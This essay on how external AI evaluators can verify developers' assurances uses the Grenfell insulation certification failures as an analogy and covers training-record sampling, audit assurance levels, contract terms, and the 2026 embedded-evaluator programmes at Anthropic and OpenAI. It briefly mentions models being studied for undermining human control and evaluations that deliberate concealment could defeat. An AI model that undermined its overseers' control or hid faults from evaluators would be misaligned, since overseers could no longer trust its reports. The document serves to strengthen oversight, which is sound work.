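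Kingspan made some of the insulation, a foam called K15. In 2005 a wall containing K15 passed a large fire test. Kingspan changed the foam the following year but kept citing the old test, even after walls with the new version did very badly. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building inspectors, issued a certificate in 2009 that wrongly described K15 as a material of limited combustibility. According to the inquiry, LABC had uncritically adopted Kingspan's suggested wording. A certifier could have asked whether Kingspan still sold the foam it had tested, and whether a pass in one wall showed anything about other walls.

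Most of the insulation on the tower was RS5000, a foam from another manufacturer, Celotex. A wall containing it failed a fire test in early 2014. Celotex tried again a few months later with fire-resistant boards hidden at critical points in the wall, and passed. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, left the boards out of its report, and LABC then certified RS5000. No one could have learned about the boards from the report, so LABC has a better excuse on that point. But it still had no good reason to treat one wall's pass as approval for tall buildings in general.

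The inquiry blamed the manufacturers most and found that BRE had been complicit with Celotex. It also held the certifiers responsible, even though the manufacturers had deceived them. It thought Arconic and Kingspan had succeeded in this deceit largely because the BBA was incompetent, and that the BBA, which depended on manufacturers for its income, had been too willing to accommodate them. It also criticised the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which was supposed to supervise the certifiers. Arconic denies that it misled any certification body or sold an unsafe product, and Kingspan says its past failings did not cause the tragedy.

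Being lied to therefore excuses an evaluator only for missing what the lie concealed. Celotex's hidden boards were hard to discover, but the BBA could have noticed the missing cassette test from the evidence it already had. So an AI evaluator should check every sentence of her conclusion against the tests behind it before asking whether the developer is honest.

### Checks an AI evaluator can make

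The K15 case resembles assurance A in the invented case, which was that the tested checkpoint is the one customers use. An evaluator can check this by giving both versions the same questions and comparing their answers. If the two versions give recognisably different answers to 2 per cent of questions, 200 random questions have a 98 per cent chance of showing at least one difference. A model's answers also vary by chance, so the evaluator first has to run the same version twice to learn how much variation is normal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop statistical signatures of this kind, but warn that a match between checkpoints is not enough. A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools without changing the checkpoint, and a new tool can matter more than a new round of training.

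Written questionnaires take little effort and leave a record. They work best when the questions are about events rather than policies, and when the developer records who checked each answer, what they looked at and when. A missing detail is a warning sign. A questionnaire won't reveal an error that nobody at the developer has noticed, unless a specific question prompts somebody to look.

Interviews help with subjects the evaluator didn't know to ask about. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots". For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR also received internal documents that already existed. Such documents are valuable because their writers weren't trying to reassure an evaluator.

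The most direct check on assurance B would be to inspect the inputs to training. An evaluator, or someone she trusts inside the company, would take a random sample of the records sent to the graders and look for chains of thought in them. This would have been fairly little work for the developers that made the error. Redwood Research guessed, without inside knowledge, that Anthropic could have noticed its most extensive fault in a few person-hours when it affected earlier models, and could have built a fairly reliable process for catching such faults in a couple of person-weeks. By that estimate, an outsider who can't see the records has a good excuse for missing the fault, but a developer doesn't.

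### How many samples are enough

If a share *f* of the records is faulty and the evaluator draws *n* of them independently at random, the chance that she finds at least one faulty record is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of records that are faulty | Samples drawn | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 95% |
| 8% | 100 | 99.98% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 95% |

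Anthropic's two accidents differed in size by about this much. Checking a hundred samples would almost certainly have exposed the accident that affected 8 per cent of training episodes, but would have had at most about a 1 per cent chance of exposing the one that affected fewer than one in ten thousand. Reading 30,000 records at a minute each would take a person 500 hours, so an evaluator needs an automated test for rare faults.

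If a researcher reads *n* records and finds no faults, she can be 95 per cent confident that the faulty share is below roughly 3/*n*. After 100 clean records, that limit is 3 per cent, which would allow up to 300,000 faulty episodes in a run of ten million. She should therefore report "fewer than about 3 per cent" rather than "none".

The formula fails if the samples aren't independent. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50 types of task, in equal amounts, and four of them (8 per cent) have faulty graders. If the evaluator draws her 100 records from only five types, she has just a 35 per cent chance of including a faulty one. She should take some records from every type, and extra ones from the end of training, where Redwood Research thought even a small number of faults might affect a model's behaviour.

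The person reading the records also has to know what she is looking for. Even if she overlooks half of the faulty records, a sample of 100 will probably reveal a large fault. The chance is 98.3 per cent for a fault affecting 8 per cent of records. But no number of samples will help if the developer wants to hide something and chooses which records she sees.

### What each level of audit takes on trust

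Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditors verify for themselves. The last column gives their judgement in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditors take on trust | What they can and cannot detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | They can find obvious gaps between policies and documents, but no deliberate concealment. | Possible already |
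| 2: moderate | That the areas they sample are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | They can find carelessness and favourable results picked from a larger set, but not sophisticated fraud or secret training runs. | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | They can find most concealment and any large undisclosed training run, but not collusion among several parties or tampered hardware. | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
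| 4: very high | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | They can find deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, but perhaps not an entirely new way of cheating. | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At the first level of auditing, a team spends from a few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly querying it. Brundage and colleagues very tentatively put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, auditors work for months, repeat some of the company's own tests, read samples of its training logs and interview staff from several departments. This costs perhaps $1 million or more. The upper two levels, which weren't feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, require continuous access and records that the company can't secretly alter. The top level also requires unannounced inspections. These two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage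 and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

The invented team had about the first level of access, so it had to take some things on trust, including the false answer about training. With the second level, it might have found the scoring in the training logs. The levels also help in judging blame. Readers can expect an evaluator to find what her level of access would reveal and to tell them what it would not. Even at the first level, a good evaluator can notice that a test is missing, as the BBA could have noticed that a test of the cassettes was missing.

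Even a good audit can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when an important assumption fails. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year and again after events such as a new release or a serious incident. For fast-changing matters, such as how the public version behaves, they want automatic monitoring. Aviation already has a similar rule, under which an organisation that no longer meets the requirements has to apply to amend its approval.

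Under this scheme, the invented team's conclusion would have lapsed on the day the team learned that B was false, without an argument over whether to withdraw it. But if every small change to a filter cancelled a certificate, customers would soon ignore cancellations, so the parties need to agree beforehand which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

### Terms to agree before the study

Most developers negotiate a separate confidential contract with each evaluator. An evaluator has the most influence over the contract before the developer has her results, so she should raise the possibility then that one of the developer's assurances is false. The hypothetical team could ask for four terms next time.

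| Term | Possible wording | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed assurances | "A named engineer has checked the training configuration and confirms that no grader received the chain of thought." | The contact would have had to ask the engineers before answering. |
| Notice of changes | "The developer will tell the team within five working days if it learns that an assurance was wrong or is no longer true." | The team would not have depended on hearing of the error by chance. |
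| Right to re-open old tests | "The developer will keep the tested checkpoint and training logs for two years and let the team use them to repeat affected tests." | The team could have started its re-test at once. |
| Right to publish a withdrawal | "The team may state at any time, without approval, that it no longer supports a named conclusion." | The developer could not have used the contract to keep the notice off the report. |

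A developer's lawyers will probably want to add "to the best of our knowledge" to the signed assurances. That is reasonable, because an engineer can't rule out a fault she has overlooked. But the phrase is of little use unless she also says what she checked. If she writes, "We searched the settings of all 50 graders on 3 March and found none that received the chain of thought," the team can judge how far to trust her assurance and will know what to check if doubts arise.

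Evaluators owe developers similar terms, because evaluators' test environments can also be faulty. The commentary in SC Media recommends that evaluators tell a customer about a serious defect in a shared test environment, even if they found it while testing someone else's model. To keep the number of warnings manageable, this would cover only settings that the customer's own tests had used. The customer could also ask the evaluator to work out which of its past tests the defect affected. The contract has to include that right from the start, because an evaluator who hasn't kept the records can't answer later.

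Some common standards now exist. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends disclosing the system tested, the tools it had, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the checks made on the results. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, which require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbid payment that depends on the result. If many evaluators insist on the same terms, a developer can't avoid them by choosing a more accommodating evaluator.

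### Developers' objections to closer checking

Developers object that closer checks would expose their secrets. Training methods are worth a great deal to competitors, and several developers may share one evaluator, who can't forget what she saw at one company when she visits another. Companies considering a merger face the same problem. They often have a separate "clean team" examine the sensitive material, and keep its members out of any decision in which they could use it. Similarly, one evaluator could inspect the grader records on the developer's premises and report only how many were faulty.

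The security objection is more serious. Giving an outsider access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or to the details of its safeguards adds another person whom an attacker could bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues mention experiments with secure hardware that lets evaluators run tests without either side seeing the other's confidential material, but these have so far involved only small systems that no customer uses. Until such methods work at full scale, evaluators should ask for the least dangerous information that would settle the question. They can check assurance B by seeing what the graders received, without getting a copy of the model.

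Checks also take time. If a release waits three weeks for an inspection, customers go without a better model for that time, and a competitor with lower standards may gain. A developer can shorten the delay by keeping good records during training and letting evaluators sample them while the model is still in development. Evaluators can help by only asking to check assumptions that their findings depend on. Some delay will remain, and for a low-stakes finding the developer may be right that a check isn't worth the wait.

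An evaluator with the right to publish a withdrawal might use it hastily or to get attention. The contract could therefore give the developer two working days to point out factual errors before a notice appears. It shouldn't give the developer a veto, because the developer could then block the notices the right was meant to protect.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company should give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so even if the others did not. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Such evaluators could check many of a company's assurances for themselves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final checkpoint start too late,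 because some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to these employees as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in a few categories defined in advance, but METR may then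 say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this degree of access to Anthropic. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes them. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays for its work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, while a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

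OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a different task and terms. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine human control. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

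Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff would start work in early December on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, with access to some raw chains of thought. Transluce acknowledges that this is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

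Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Attestation makes the company check an informal remark and take responsibility for it, which might have prevented the mistake in the invented case. But OpenAI could also decline in order to keep an accurate but unwelcome remark out of a report, so readers should note any statement it declined to confirm.

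The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Von Arx objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

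Access doesn't guarantee independence, either. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges is right that no law requires Anthropic to keep giving METR access, and an evaluator that can be dismissed is a weaker check than a bank examiner. But this criticism is about whether METR would report bad news and be able to act on it, and METR would first have to find out. With employee-like access, it could ask the engineers who ran the training whether a grader read the chain of thought, then check their answer against the records.
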